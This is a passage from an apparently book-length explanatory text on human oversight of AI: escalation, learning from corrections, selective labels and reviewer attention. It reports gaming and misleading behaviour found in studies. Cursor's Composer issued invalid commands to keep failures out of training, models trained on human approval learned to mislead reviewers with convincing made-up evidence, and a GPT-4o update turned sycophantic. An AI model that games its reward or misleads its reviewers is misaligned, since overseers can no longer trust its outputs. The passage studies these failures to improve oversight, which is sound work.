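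Waymo argued to Senator Markey that the raw number of requests means little, because a car may send one even when it could proceed confidently, and it usually resolves the question before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changes what a car does, which would show how much the cars depend on people. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret, along with its internal policy on the ratio of agents to vehicles.

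Two incidents show how this kind of escalation can fail. In the first, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. This account comes from Markey's office, which cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that studies transport accidents. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions, but this one didn't. The car's software asked for help, as escalation requires, but the person made the mistake, as when an insurance reviewer overturns a correct decision.

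The second incident was a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the requests began to rise far above their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, some cars stood at intersections, and congestion got worse. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

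On a normal day, cars run into difficulties at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. The blackout made hundreds of cars uncertain at once for the same reason. An insurer could face a similar surge if a new drug lowered the AI's confidence on 5,000 claims in one day, although claims can be set aside for later review, unlike cars stopped in an intersection.

One precaution is to reduce the work when the staff are busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes taxis out of service if necessary. Another is to make sure that a vehicle is safe without an answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that an Aurora driverless truck that gets no response should carry out a safe maneuver on its own, such as leaving the freeway. After the blackout, Waymo introduced alerts for sudden surges in requests and a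 way to mark an area as having no power, so that its cars there send fewer requests and make more decisions themselves. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents' answers prevented mistakes, which Waymo doesn't publish.

The main evidence about situations in which a car never asked for help is what happens on the road. Companies have to report crashes to regulators, and Waymo says, based on its own comparison, that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. Crashes are good ground truth for the worst errors because they are hard to overlook, but a car that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything may leave no record outside the company. Waymo logs and audits every exchange with an agent, and the certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the remote assistance program in 2025, but neither check covers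 the moments when a car should have asked for help and didn't.

### Evidence on the unescalated cases

| System | What brings in a person | Share that reaches a person | Evidence about the rest | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A score of 10 brings in a second reader | All, and about 12% reach a second reader | Cancers diagnosed later | University and hospital researchers |
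| Record audit | Stated confidence below a threshold | 29.6% (Sonnet 5), 39.2% (GPT-5.4) | Reference verdicts | Scale AI, which didn't make the agents |
| Claude Code | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Not stated | Flagged sessions, planted dangers | Mostly Anthropic, its maker |
| Waymo taxis | A request from the car | Withheld | Crashes, long stops | Mostly Waymo, its maker |

Only the screening trial and the record audit have independent ground truth for the full range of cases that weren't escalated. The trial provides stronger evidence because it involved real patients and radiologists, while the audit had to assume how well its reviewers would perform. Public and charitable bodies funded the trial, so its results don't depend on claims by the company that sells the AI.

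Most of the figures for Claude Code and Waymo come from companies that benefit if the systems look safe. Both companies have published unflattering numbers, such as the 17 percent miss rate and the 1,593 stops, which makes selective reporting a little less worrying. But Waymo released the number of stops after a regulator asked for it, and a federal investigation traced the school bus incident to a remote agent's mistake. No comparable public body seems to investigate when a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

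Independent ground truth can also arrive late. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. By then, there was a newer version of the AI. Anthropic changed its classifier within months of first describing it. If Anthropic had to wait three years to find out what the classifier had missed, the results would be for a version no longer in use.

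The insurer can't rely on errors coming to light as tumors do, because appeals expose only some of them. Instead, it could have specialists determine the right decision on 50 randomly chosen high-confidence claims a day. After 30 days they would have checked 1,500 claims and found about 33 errors, enough to notice if the error rate among high-confidence claims had doubled.

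## Learning from human corrections

With escalation, the insurer's staff correct 270 wrong decisions a day. Each correction helps one patient, and it could help many more if it also stopped the AI from repeating the mistake. *Correction feedback* means using people's changes to a system's outputs to improve its later outputs. It takes little extra work, because the staff already read those claims.

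### From one correction to a new version

Suppose the AI refuses to pay for a second MRI scan because the policy covers one a year. A reviewer knows that the policy makes an exception after surgery, so she changes the decision to "pay". The insurer records the claim as the AI saw it, both decisions and, ideally, her reason. It can then use the record in several ways:

- as a rule, by instructing the AI to look for recent surgery before it applies the limit;
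- as a stored example, which the AI sees whenever a similar claim arrives;
- as a reason for a new threshold, so that more claims for repeat scans go to a person;
- as training data, which adjusts the model's weights along with thousands of other corrections.

A rule takes effect at once, and anyone can read or delete it. Retraining can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, but it may also change decisions unrelated to scans. Either way, the insurer should test the new version on claims with known answers before using it.

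Bugbot, an AI from the coding-tool company Cursor, uses rules when it comments on possible bugs in proposed code changes. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the software turns developers' reactions into candidate rules and evaluates them on later changes. It activates rules that gather enough support and can disable them if reactions turn negative. Developers had enabled this feature for more than 110,000 code repositories, which produced over 44,000 rules.

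An edit is more informative than a rejection because it shows what the answer should have been, not only that something was wrong with it. The difference hardly matters when the only choices are "pay" and "deny", but a reviewer who rejects a three-page letter doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Bugbot collects both kinds of signal by letting developers downvote a comment or explain the problem in a reply. Some systems also treat silence as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion setup that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was only interrupted.

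A user's complaint can partly replace an edit. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original response with what the model would have done if it had already seen the user's next message. If that message is "too formal", the comparison shows which wording to change, so nobody has to rewrite the text.

Human edits can also mislead a model trained on them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which an AI had drafted notes from the conversation. They estimate that over 45 percent of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the information given to the AI doesn't support. For example, a doctor might add a lab result that the AI never saw. A model trained to produce the edited note from the original information would learn to make up lab results.

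To test this, the researchers had another AI simulate clinicians editing summaries of hospital stays. Training on all the edits brought the model's summaries closer to the ones doctors had written, but also added unsupported content. When the researchers first removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style, the model kept much of the improvement and mostly avoided adding unsupported content.

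### Choosing which cases to ask about

In active learning, the system chooses which cases a person reviews. Suppose an insurance plan pays for physiotherapy that starts within a certain number of days after an injury, and the AI has to learn the limit from examples. The insurer sorts 1,000 past claims by delay. If a reviewer says the middle claim should be paid, every claim with a shorter delay should be paid too, which settles half of the claims. Each further answer halves the rest, so ten answers are enough to find the limit. Reviewing ten claims picked at random would leave about 170 undecided on average.

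Few real decisions depend on a single number, and one early wrong answer would send this search into the wrong half. Practical systems usually send reviewers the cases where the model is least certain, or where several models disagree. Escalation selects similar cases, but its purpose is to prevent errors today rather than to teach the AI. If 400 uncertain claims concern the same new drug, an insurer should have someone read all 400 to prevent errors, but to teach the AI it might ask about only five and spend the remaining time on other kinds of claims.

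### Correcting a system's own mistakes

A driving system's actions affect which situations it meets next, whereas the insurer's claims arrive regardless of what the AI decided before. If a driving system learns only by copying a good driver, a small mistake can lead it into a situation the driver never faced, where it has no example to copy.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes compound when a system imitates an expert. Suppose the system errs in 0.1 percent of the situations that the expert would meet. Over 100 steps, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes if its mistakes didn't affect the situations it met later. When they do, the guaranteed upper limit on the average is the error rate times the square of the number of steps, or 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes.

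Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the system learns to copy her.
2. The system acts on its own.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each situation the system got into.
4. The system retrains on all the examples so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The team tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off the edge. More laps of expert driving didn't help the copying system, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five one-lap rounds of training, and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the copying system often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed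 how to get free of one.

Corrections to a deployed system share DAgger's main advantage, because they concern situations the system actually encounters. But DAgger's expert responds to every situation, including those where the system would have been confident, while the insurer's staff see only a tenth of the claims.

### Preferences and translations

Many edits express a preference rather than correct an error. If someone always turns an AI's summaries into bullet points, it would help if the AI used bullet points from the start. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a language model compares each draft with the edited version and describes the preference that would explain the changes. The software stores this description with the document and adds it to the model's instructions when a similar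 document comes up, so the model's weights never change and the user can read and correct what the system has inferred.

In the main tests, GPT-4 played the user, with different preferences for each kind of document. Over 200 documents per task, the method reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. A simpler method that inferred one preference from all past edits increased the editing of summaries by 20 percent, since a style that suits a film review doesn't suit a news article. Seven people also compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 of the pairs the majority preferred the method's summary to the best alternative's.

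Edits can also be used to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of doing this and found that no single method was always the right choice, but a combination worked best in both domains tested.

Translators were correcting machine drafts, a task they call post-editing, long before chatbots existed. Suppose the manager with the Japanese contract hires a translator to correct the AI's version, which translates "consideration" as careful thought. The translator replaces that with the legal term for what each side gives in exchange. The corrected sentence can become training data or go into a translation memory, a store of approved translations that translators can reuse for similar sentences.

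The usual measure of post-editing is the number of changes divided by the length of the corrected text. Six changes in a 40-word sentence give an edit rate of 15 percent. But a low rate can mean that the draft was good or that the translator was in a hurry. A translator paid by the word has a reason to leave acceptable sentences unchanged, and a system trained on the result learns its own phrasing as if the translator preferred it.

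### A coding product that retrains every few hours

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that it handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company trained it on which suggestions people accepted. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

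0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Like Chow's rule for escalation, this turns the costs of two mistakes into a threshold, but here the threshold becomes part of the model's training.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

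Optimizing for acceptance alone is risky. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimized its rival product, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how much of the accepted text programmers keep.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In trials with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up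 messages.

The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. Composer acts by issuing commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, but Cursor noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

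Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with it. This is plausible for both of these tricks, because they leave the user without the code she asked for. But if the code has a subtle security flaw that she doesn't notice, she keeps the code, and it counts as a success in the reward.

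### What the insurer's corrections leave out

Composer's first trick worked because some failures never reached the training data. The insurer's training data has a similar gap, because nobody corrects the 200 errors in the 9,000 claims that its staff don't read.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes encountering it as a student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. If the AI recommended refusing a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed who was right, but if it recommended granting a loan that an officer had refused, there was no record to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social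 Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions have the same structure, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have turned up for trial.

A model trained on such data estimates a narrower probability than it seems to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X, from P(Y | X, D = 1), which is that chance only among cases that a person had already selected.

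At the insurer, this makes the AI look better than it is. The staff find 270 errors, so a manager who assumes the unread claims are fine would put the error rate at 2.7 percent instead of 5. Suppose retraining the AI on the corrections removes two thirds of the errors in the kinds of claims the staff read but no other errors, and the same kinds of claims still get low scores.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
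|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 1,000 escalated claims | 300 | 100 |
| Errors in the 9,000 other claims | 200 | 200 |
| Errors the staff find | 270 | 90 |
| Error rate the insurer measures | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| True error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Escaped errors | 230 | 210 |

The measured error rate falls by two thirds, but the number of escaped errors falls by only 9 percent. In practice, some lessons would carry over. If the AI learns about the surgery exception from an escalated claim, it may also stop making that mistake in claims it was confident about. But confident errors often have different causes, such as a policy that gives an ordinary word a special meaning, and corrections to uncertain claims may never address those.

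The training data also contain mistakes. The staff approve 730 of the claims they read, and 30 of those approvals are wrong. The insurer records these 30 as correct answers, so retraining reinforces the errors.

Changing the threshold can make the gap permanent. Suppose the staff overturn only 1 percent of the AI's decisions on the dental claims they read, and the insurer sensibly stops escalating dental claims. If the AI later gets worse at them, there will be no corrections to reveal it.

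One response is to fill the gap with assumptions. "Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency" proposes that where experts consistently make the same decision, the system should treat that decision as correct. This is reasonable when the experts are usually right, but the system also copies any mistake they all make. The approach can't help with the insurer's 9,000 claims, because no expert has decided them.

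Another is to calculate the best and worst cases. If the insurer knows nothing about the unread claims, anywhere from none to all of them could be wrong, so its error rate is between 2.7 and 92.7 percent. D'Amour explains that for loans, the width of the range depends on how many applicants the AI would accept but the officers refused. A randomized trial can narrow the range by combining the loans that two groups of officers granted. The insurer has an easier option because it can open any claim it likes, whereas granting loans at random to people who seem unlikely to repay is expensive, and releasing defendants at random could be dangerous.

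### Learning what reviewers approve

Even if people reviewed every output, training on their judgments would teach a system to produce what they approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how far approval can diverge from correctness. They gave small models (7 billion parameters) two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

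The team then trained the models on rewards that imitated human judgment. For the questions, one reward model was trained on public votes between chatbots' responses, and another on people's evaluations of arguments on the same kind of task. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

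| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at either task, but they were better at seeming right. They supported wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but usually failed the reviewer's first test.

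The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being lazy. In a control experiment, models trained on true correctness improved at the task and misled people far less often, which also points to the reward as the cause. But all the reviewers worked under time limits, and the models are now old. The result shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current systems.

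The same thing would be hard to spot at the insurer. If training on approvals lowered the staff's catch rate from 90 to 66 percent, a drop similar to the ones for the questions, they would find 198 errors a day instead of 270. The records would show fewer corrections, just as they would if the AI had improved.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the model became unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

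Part of the problem comes from human preferences. The same paper cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models more agreeable at the expense of truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that flattery is one symptom of a wider indifference to truth, which also appears as empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges can be fooled too, so replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't remove the danger.

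### Better sources of labels

One remedy is to collect feedback after people have seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper. When the shopper rated the advice immediately, training raised satisfaction, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely told a shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the three models had it. When the shopper rated the advice only after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

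That training used simulated outcomes, which avoids the long wait for real ones. Real outcomes can also be available only for selected cases, since we can't observe whether a treatment would have worked for a patient who never received it.

A second remedy is a blind second review, in which another reviewer decides the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. This protects against automation bias and keeps the AI's arguments from swaying the second reviewer. Suppose the insurer does this for 50 of the 730 claims that its staff approve each day. In 30 days, that covers 1,500 approvals, about 62 of them wrong. If the second reviewers catch 90 percent of those, the insurer learns of about 55 errors that it would otherwise have used as correct examples, and it can estimate how many errors its staff miss. But a blind reviewer has to do the task herself, which is feasible for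 a routine claim, takes far more work for a large program, and is impossible when no available person could do the task.

The most direct way to address selective labels is to review some confident cases on purpose. The insurer's 50 random checks a day, which measure the error rate among high-confidence claims, can also provide training data. But they find only about 33 errors in 30 days, while the staff correct 8,100 escalated claims, so the 33 would barely influence the training if every correction counted equally. The insurer can fix this by giving each checked claim 180 times the weight of an escalated one, because each represents 9,000 / 50, or 180, confident claims. The 33 errors then count as about 6,000, which is how many errors the confident claims contain in 30 days.

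Large weights also magnify mistakes, because one wrong label counts 180 times. The insurer therefore has good reason to give these claims to specialists and to keep some of them out of the training data, so that it can test the next version on high-confidence claims that version hasn't trained on.

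## How well people catch AI errors

In most of the examples so far, the insurer's staff catch 90 percent of the errors in the claims they read, no matter how long they have been reading or how rare the errors are. Real reviewers are less consistent because their attention drifts over long sessions, they overlook rare events, they defer to machines, and they lose skills they don't use. Psychologists described all of these problems before ChatGPT existed, and in recent experiments with AI tools, people have caught far fewer than 90 percent of the errors.

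### Long watches

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the test named after him, people watch a pointer move around a clocklike dial and report the occasional double step. His results, published in 1948, showed that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour.

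*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also made the decline much smaller.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A reviewer who catches fewer errors may have become worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones, or she may have become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well:

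sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of correct decisions has a sensitivity of 3.34. If she becomes more reluctant to overturn decisions, and does so for only 0.5 percent of correct ones, she catches 78 percent of errors at the same sensitivity. The insurer could offset this by making it easier to object, for example by letting her pass doubtful claims to a colleague. If her sensitivity has dropped instead, she can get back to catching 90 percent only by overturning more than 2 percent of correct decisions.

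Early experiments gave conflicting evidence. Klein and Feltmate also consider that people may stop looking for a while, so that they catch fewer errors and also raise fewer false alarms. This is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two possibilities. Making it easier to object won't help a reviewer who approves claims without reading them.

### Rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more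 than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible causes: people may give up the search sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or look less at things that resemble one. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses may also be slips by people used to pressing the "nothing there" button.

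A better AI makes errors rarer, so this effect should make reviewers miss a larger share of them. The better AI still helps, because reviewers miss fewer errors in total. With Wolfe's figures, people checking 1,000 images miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and three of ten when they are rare. But a manager who measured a 93 percent catch rate when errors were common would be wrong to rely on it once errors are rare, because reviewers would then catch only 70 percent.

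Escalation should benefit from the same effect. About 30 percent of the insurer's least confident claims are wrong, so the staff who read them see errors often. Only about one of the 50 high-confidence claims that specialists check each day is wrong. If the specialists miss these rare errors more often than they would miss common ones, the insurer will underestimate the number of errors in the claims nobody reads.

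The experiments used pictures, and the same numbers may not hold for reading claims or code. A reviewer who works through a file with a checklist may be less affected than someone scanning an X-ray of a suitcase.

### Automation bias

In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first case of the morning. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes a study in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic AI and had hundreds of clinicians use it to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points, even though the AI explained its answers.

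Reasonable trust in an AI is hard to distinguish from bias. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time and a thorough check takes ten minutes, skipping the check is usually sensible for a busy person. A reviewer's job, however, is to find the other 1 percent. She sees the same evidence that the AI is reliable, and the better it gets, the more often her checks find nothing.

### Skills that go unused

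Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves industrial plant operators two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and makes them worse at both. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after a long time only monitoring it, she may overshoot in both directions like a beginner. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

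Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. If so, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they seldom need a person to step in. The insurer would face this problem when its experienced claims staff retire and their replacements have only reviewed an AI's decisions.

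Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by the studies available at the time. Newer evidence is mostly consistent with it but limited. In a 2025 observational study, Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors started using AI in some colonoscopies, they detected fewer precancerous growths in those done without it, but something else may have changed over the same period. In the randomized experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who learned with AI were worse at debugging. These experiments are better evidence of cause, but they concern people who never acquired a skill rather than experts who lost one.

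### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

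Anthropic also published how often one side blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but 5 percent of those it missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so human review after an automatic check can add less than the reviewers' overall catch rate suggests.

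Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 percent. This looks like the decline Mackworth found, but the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain it, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have read the least.

Anthropic makes the product that did better. People would probably be more careful with their own files than with a vendor's test project, so real users may catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many, they would miss more than half. The comparison also omits how often the testers blocked harmless commands. Many users avoid the prompts, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

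### Doctors and a failing AI

Doctors may have to notice that a whole system has stopped working properly, rather than spot one bad request as the testers did. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied this with 48 participants. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

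Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had set its answers in advance so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

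The AI made one mistake in the first ten recordings, so participants would have scored 90 percent by copying it. They scored 81.5 percent, so they must have rejected between 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the mistake. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, and participants caught 58.3 percent of those errors. They would have caught 50 percent by guessing at random between the two possible answers.

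In the group that answered first, accuracy before the AI's advice stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder and people were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, although those answers were no worse than before. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

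The experiment was artificial in several ways. Few real systems go from 90 percent to zero in 40 cases, the blocks always came in the same order, and the participants had no patient to examine. A slower failure might be even harder to notice, but a doctor who could see the rest of the patient's record might catch more errors.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard at the start and the second one later. This fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

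In one exception to the average, the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone. Those participants could ask follow-up questions and look up quotations in the text. In the heart-sound study, participants could only accept or reject the AI's one-word answer, "normal" or "abnormal". A reviewer's ability to investigate an answer may matter as much as how closely she pays attention.

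### Whether to approve every step

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than she can read them, and it interrupts her with requests for approval until she stops paying close attention. She then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is right if it passes its tests. Because she does less of the work herself, she also becomes less able to judge it.

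Mitchell and colleagues add that if the developer counts a tired user's approvals as successes in training, the system may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make the next user's review even worse.

The claim about approval fatigue agrees with the results from Anthropic's testers, and the claim about training agrees with those of Wen and colleagues, whose models became better at seeming right. The evidence that supervising agents does lasting damage to people's judgment is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, but that finding is little evidence of whether they could still review an essay.

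One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The workloads do differ, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, which suggests that some adaptation is already happening. However, more interruptions don't prove that they catch more errors.

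Anthropic also accepts that users tune out repeated prompts. In April 2026 it proposed that people decide on the agent's strategy and limits and keep the power to stop it, without having to approve each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review, edit and approve the agent's whole plan before anything happens, and can still intervene while it works.

Both sides agree that approving every step works badly, but they differ over whether someone who no longer follows the steps will know when to intervene. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who returns to an agent after two hours lacks that feel, and a plan can't supply it because it describes only the agent's intended steps. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses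 the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does, and warns that small mistakes there can spread quickly across connected systems.

Limits enforced by software avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on anyone's attention. In auto mode, for example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command herself. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such limits. But a limit works only for dangers someone anticipated, and people still have to notice the rest.

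### Judging first

In the heart-sound study, asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's showed no benefit. On the last ten recordings, 52.1 percent of final answers were correct among participants who judged first, compared with 64.6 percent among those who saw the AI's answer first. With only ten recordings and 24 people in each group, this isn't strong evidence that judging first does harm. Judging first should protect reviewers from automation bias, and some earlier experiments suggested that techniques of this kind reduce overreliance.

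The group that judged first became less accurate when its members revised their answers. An insurer could avoid this by not asking reviewers to revise. In the blind second review from the previous section, the reviewer never sees the AI's decision. Software compares the two decisions, and a third person can settle disagreements. This takes more staff time, but it prevents reviewers from abandoning a correct judgment because the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues note that deciding cases independently may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

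### Holding reviewers accountable

The evidence is mixed on whether making people answer for their mistakes helps them detect rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording improved people's detection overall but didn't reduce the additional misses that come with rarity. Mackworth found that urging his participants to pay attention didn't help them. This is another reason to doubt that accountability would help, because it can't restore attention that a person is unable to sustain.

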